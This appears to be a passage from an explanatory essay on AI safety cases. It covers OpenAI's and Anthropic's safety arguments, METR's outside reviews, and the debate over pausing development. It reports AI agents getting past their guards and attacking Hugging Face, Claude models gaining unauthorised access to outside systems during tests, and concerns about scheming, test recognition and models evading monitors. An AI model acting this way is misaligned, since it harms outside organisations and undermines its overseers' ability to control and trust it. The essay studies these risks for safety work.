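The other part concerns scope. Clymer and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly chosen training goal, a well-known hazard, becomes relevant only when the damage reaches that level. A model that flatters its users could do psychological harm to many people without meeting the definition. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when millions of people use a system.

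Feakins and colleagues draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) with the goal that an advanced AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazardous events: the model helps someone with weapons of mass destruction, or it hides its true aims. For each event, they list what the developer does during development, at deployment and afterwards, and how to deal with the risk that remains after each measure. For example, if a developer cannot remove all dangerous information from the training data, it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Since that training is imperfect, it also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Someone with the authority to do so then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

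Defenders of the AI research can reply that Goemans and colleagues present their template as a building block rather than a complete case, and expect cases for more capable systems to inform decisions about training too. Safety cases can also have a wider scope, as in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). It comes from the same safety engineering tradition as Feakins and colleagues, covers narrow and general-purpose AI, and considers social as well as technical aspects of safety.

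The timing is harder to change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that aircraft engineers specify what a system will do before they build it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. A safety case written at the design stage therefore could not list hazards from abilities nobody expected. The paper recommends updating the case continually as the developer learns more. This would also help the retailer, whose model may come from a supplier that changes it without notice. After such a change, the retailer would have to repeat the 3,000 tests, but not the proof.

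Starting the assurance case earlier would not solve the problem of evidence either. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which reasoning about safety rules reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those figures come from tests, and a model that recognises tests could behave differently outside them. A record of sensible decisions during development makes a case more credible, but the developer still has to show that the decisions worked.

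The usual standard of acceptable risk doesn't transfer easily to AI either. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm seems infinite. They suggest that the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle eases the problem. This principle lets developers stop reducing a risk once the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is grossly disproportionate when the potential loss is infinite, so the principle by itself would never allow deployment. Someone first has to decide what probability of such a harm is tolerable, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

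### What is the system?

Even a developer who starts early must first define what the case covers. Long (2026) describes this process in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, drawing on experience as a doctoral student among safety engineers at the University of York. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, which usually contains the parts of the world the designer controls. Some risks are left out of the argument if the boundary is too small, but if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things that nobody on the project can control. The engineers then state the conditions in which the system will operate and usually limit the argument to its intended use.

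Long argues that, for a highly capable AI, these steps run into the unsolved scientific problems of agent foundations, a field of theoretical research into what an agent is and how its goals and beliefs work. If that is right, developers cannot simply adopt the methods of safety engineering and leave the theory for later.

The retailer can draw its boundary fairly easily around the model, the permission layer and the order database. Drawing a boundary would be much harder for an agent that can write programs, rent computers and hire people. A program the agent starts on someone else's server is outside the developer's control, yet it acts on the agent's instructions. The intended use is also unclear. Engineers distinguish the use a designer intended from an attack by a hostile user, but an agent that pursues its own aim fits neither description.

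Some of this difficulty predates highly capable AI. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who prevents misuse of an autonomous vehicle, and who takes over when it leaves the environment its safety case covers, since there may be no driver to do either. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, observe that people's descriptions of an operating environment depend on how they understand its variations. A self-driving car may react to differences its designers did not think worth describing.

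A safety analysis can cover the whole organisation around an AI agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three methods from safety engineering to an AI coding agent used inside a leading AI company. Analysts use these methods to find hazards that arise from the way people, software and procedures interact, as well as from the failure of single parts. The researchers do not offer a definitive assessment, because it would need operational data that companies do not publish. The methods widen the scope of the analysis but do not determine how far it should extend.

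Another answer is to define the worst events that the system must withstand. The designers of a nuclear plant choose the largest tsunami they consider credible and design for that, rather than listing every possible wave. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same approach for AI but accept that the relevant events may be hard to enumerate. Unlike tsunamis, which differ mainly in size, an agent's possible actions differ in kind.

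The most practical answer is to enforce a boundary instead of trying to discover one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple external guards that keep a system within a region known to be safe. Operators of a nuclear reactor measure a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, instead of following every process in the core, and a protection system steps in when one of those quantities leaves its safe range. The permission layer does something similar for the retailer's agent. A guard can also define the system for a more capable agent, but only while the agent cannot get past it. OpenAI's agents got past their guards before they attacked Hugging Face.

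## How rigorous are the safety arguments that AI developers give now?

In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue training it, as well as before they release it. The proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. OpenAI writes that the documents for each training run would ideally amount to a safety case, but calls this "an aspirational north star". It concedes that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

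### OpenAI's reviews

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how safety arguments are reviewed under OpenAI's training guidelines. The training team writes an argument that explains how it discourages bad behaviour and how it contains and monitors the model. Another employee then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every run that depends on that argument.

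The dissent is close to the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and under the pause plan, a defeater is a reason to stop. The weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Under the guidelines, though, auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can see it too. That committee has used its powers before. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

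OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, with a review between stages. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating the model. It adds alignment tests and close monitoring for staff use, and protection against large-scale misuse for public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

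The 35-second figure is a good example of a falsifiable claim, since anyone with access could time a halt. But it is measured from the order to halt, so it excludes any time the model spends misbehaving before anybody notices. The seven-day response that Barrett and colleagues analysed had a similar gap.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before external release once a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could do severe harm without safeguards. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* outlines how its research might eventually combine into safety cases for much more capable systems.

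METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved inadequate. The companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by outsiders.

Anthropic still publishes long arguments about risk, but it has since weakened its promise to halt if they fail. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including that the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues that a company is far more effective at raising standards across the industry if it is at the frontier.

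### What the law asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a safety argument. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which are called defeaters in assurance cases.

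US state laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, and is the first US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

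OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal use. This is a serious gap in the safety arguments, because the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test rather than a released product.

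### Anthropic's argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to 15 July. It considers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, and rates novel and non-novel weapons separately. A security blogger's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that two of the four ratings had worsened since February, though none was above "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

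The argument about misalignment takes up more than 65 pages. It mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. It consists of eight claims:

| Anthropic's claim | Its job in the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | If models cannot hide what they do, tests and monitoring are more reliable |
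| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Covers faults that Anthropic has found |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Covers hidden faults that affect a model's behaviour everywhere |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Covers hidden faults that appear only in some situations |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Adds a second barrier |
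| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment | Adds a weaker second barrier |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Rules out an important omission |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Covers people who give a model bad aims on purpose |

Anthropic's claim names the models and the date and treats internal and external use separately, which makes it more precise than many published safety claims. It is less precise about the harm. The word "low" sets no limit on how often the harm may occur, and readers can disagree about what it means, as they did with "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs.

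Anthropic makes its threat model explicit and states in Claim 7 that this threat model is good enough. Goemans and colleagues had to assume something similar in their cyber template without support. But Anthropic spends only about two pages on Claim 7. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the fatal mistakes in aviation have been overlooked hazards and inadequate requirements, so Claim 7 may need more support than any other claim.

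The conclusion depends heavily on Claim 3. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the new models, and an assessment of their alignment. It judges that two of these make hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely", that the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely".

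Suppose a reader starts with even odds, and each of the four lines of evidence alone would lower the probability of misalignment to 20%. Each then favours safety by four to one. If they are independent, together they favour it by 256 to one, and the probability of misalignment falls to about 0.4%. If all four would miss the same kind of fault, the probability stays at 20%. Suppose also that "somewhat likely" in Claim 6 means a 60% chance that safeguards prevent a catastrophe. The remaining risk is about 0.16% in the first case and 8% in the second. Anthropic did not choose these numbers, but they illustrate how a judgement about independence can determine whether the same evidence justifies "very unlikely".

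Anthropic is fairly open about its assumptions. It lists four ways in which the argument could go wrong:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- They may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

These defeaters are unanswered, and the one about covert capabilities would damage several claims at once. A model that is good at hiding its actions could distort the alignment assessment behind Claim 3 and evade the monitoring behind Claims 5 and 6, so both barriers could fail together.

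A safety argument can fail because a simple assumption is false. Anthropic has filters that should stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025, when the company first released models with them, until April 2026. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. After it did, it also revised its earlier rating for non-novel weapons, according to ai.rud.is. Testing the filters would not have revealed the problem, because the false assumption was that they were on everywhere.

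### Could an outsider find the argument wrong?

In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of such reports at first. He found a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose. The August report moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic, provided the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers of the published version cannot check this, so outside reviewers with more access have to.

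The report includes a review by Claude itself. The review may catch errors of reasoning, but it is weak evidence on the main question, because that question is whether Claude can be trusted.

METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed two parts of the report under very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. Mowshowitz writes in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

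METR received extensive non-public data for its assessment of automated research at Anthropic. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

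The reason for the redactions is plausible, and may even be a good one for safety. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement, much as it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Other experts might well have interpreted it differently. In cryptography, by contrast, anyone who doubts a proof can work through it.

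Preparing for outside review can expose gaps in a developer's own checks. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured it and they could reach the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering material for METR, the outside reviewer, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

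"We found three incidents" was true in July, but a reader would naturally have taken it to mean there were only three. The larger search gives much stronger support for the claim that there were four, though it still relies on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by Claude.

### The dispute over automated research

METR's sharpest criticism concerns the danger that AI models take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model.

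METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and problematic framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The number of respondents matters because even if 20 randomly sampled people all said that the model cannot replace a researcher, as many as 14% of their colleagues could still disagree, by the same calculation as for the retailer's tests.

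Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". One answer would rarely change a conclusion, but a mistake like this in presenting evidence makes a reader wonder about the rest. The most important fault was logical. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but the argument lacked the premise that a partial speed-up would be harmless. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it could fully automate it.

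METR, which reviewed Anthropic's report, rejected its argument but agreed that the risk was very low. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. The absence of such reports is weak evidence, though it has some value because the model is widely used. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

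By August the question had become harder. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and research was going significantly faster as a result. Anthropic did not yet believe that research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Its best tests based on set tasks had saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress. According to ai.rud.is, the "low" rating for this risk was noticeably less confident than before.

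In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thinks Anthropic understated the acceleration, and finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a separate assessment for October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI.

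The two "twice as fast" figures measure different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. METR compared the models' rate of improvement with an earlier period, so it has to judge how much of the change was due to AI. A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, and here two well-informed groups could not agree. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

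### Should a safety case decide whether development continues?

If arguments as good as Anthropic's still leave this much room for judgement, it matters which decisions depend on them. Many people in the AI industry want to "pace" progress. Under one popular plan, before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it failed, it would have to halt development until it had dealt with the auditors' concerns. Westover (2026) opposes this plan in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, even though he wants AI development to slow down.

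Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements about long and confusing documents, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, and companies to carry on as before but "with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

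The premise is hard to dispute for a general-purpose model. Buhl and colleagues, who wrote one of the most detailed sketches of such a case, do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument from it. The prediction about auditors is less certain, because METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and OpenAI's safety committee asked for delays. But METR's verdict could not stop anything, and nobody knows whether METR would have been as blunt if billions of dollars had depended on it.

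The February review also raises the question of what should happen when an auditor rejects the safety argument but believes its conclusion. Any such scheme would have to answer this. If the auditor's belief is enough to approve the model, the decision rests on expert judgement, which is what Westover fears. If the auditor must also accept the argument, some models that are probably safe will be stopped. Westover lists this danger too, since a long pause could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary build powerful AI first.

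His other major objection would apply even if auditors never made a mistake. He imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. A company that paused only when the box predicted harm could still develop methods that spies steal and use elsewhere. It would also leave pausing until the last moment, like a driver who plans to brake only at the edge of a cliff and trusts the brakes to work. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid the timing problem because they require a safety argument before training continues. They do less about theft, since an argument that one training run is safe need not cover what others could do with the method.

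Before these proposals, one critic already doubted that companies would make such cases at all. The critic took "high assurance" to mean a total risk of existential catastrophe below about 0.25% over a company's lifetime. If all the evidence about a very capable model looked good but experts still put the chance that it was scheming at 3%, the company would have to reduce the risk another 12-fold by showing that its safeguards would hold even against a scheming model. The critic thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be too burdensome to achieve. The company would also have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments. A company that stopped for years to do all this would fall behind its competitors, so the critic expected companies to go ahead without a high-assurance case.

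The 0.25% figure is only one person's guess at an acceptable risk, and the critic had some sympathy for 1%. A looser limit makes the safety case easier to write but does not remove the competitive pressure. Anthropic's retreat from its unilateral commitments fits the prediction.

Westover prefers rules that don't depend on a safety argument. For example, a government could forbid companies to use any model for AI research in the first six months after making it, or could cap the computing power they spend on such research. Inspectors could check a date or a quantity of computing far more easily than Anthropic's eight claims. But such a rule would apply regardless of how dangerous a particular model is, and somebody would still have to justify choosing six months over two or twenty. Westover accepts that risk assessment matters and wants people to develop a proper science of it, but he doesn't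 think that slowing down should wait for that science.

That science probably has to start with written arguments. METR could identify the missing premise about partial automation only because Anthropic had written its reasoning down. Revision has also become part of the process. METR reviewed both the original February section and a later version with planned changes, and had earlier reviewed two versions of the report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommended in 2024 that companies share what they learn from producing and reviewing safety cases, and that governments support independent reviewers.

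Some evidence also counts against the criticism that these documents serve only to reassure. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment and disclosed that its filters had been off. A company that only wanted approval would have had little reason to do either. Its argument informed the public, but Anthropic still introduced more capable models in November despite the higher estimate, and there is little sign that the argument constrained the company.

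A shared rule might constrain companies more, because none of them would fall behind competitors by obeying it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's proposal for one. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and, at each one, have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should lie or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
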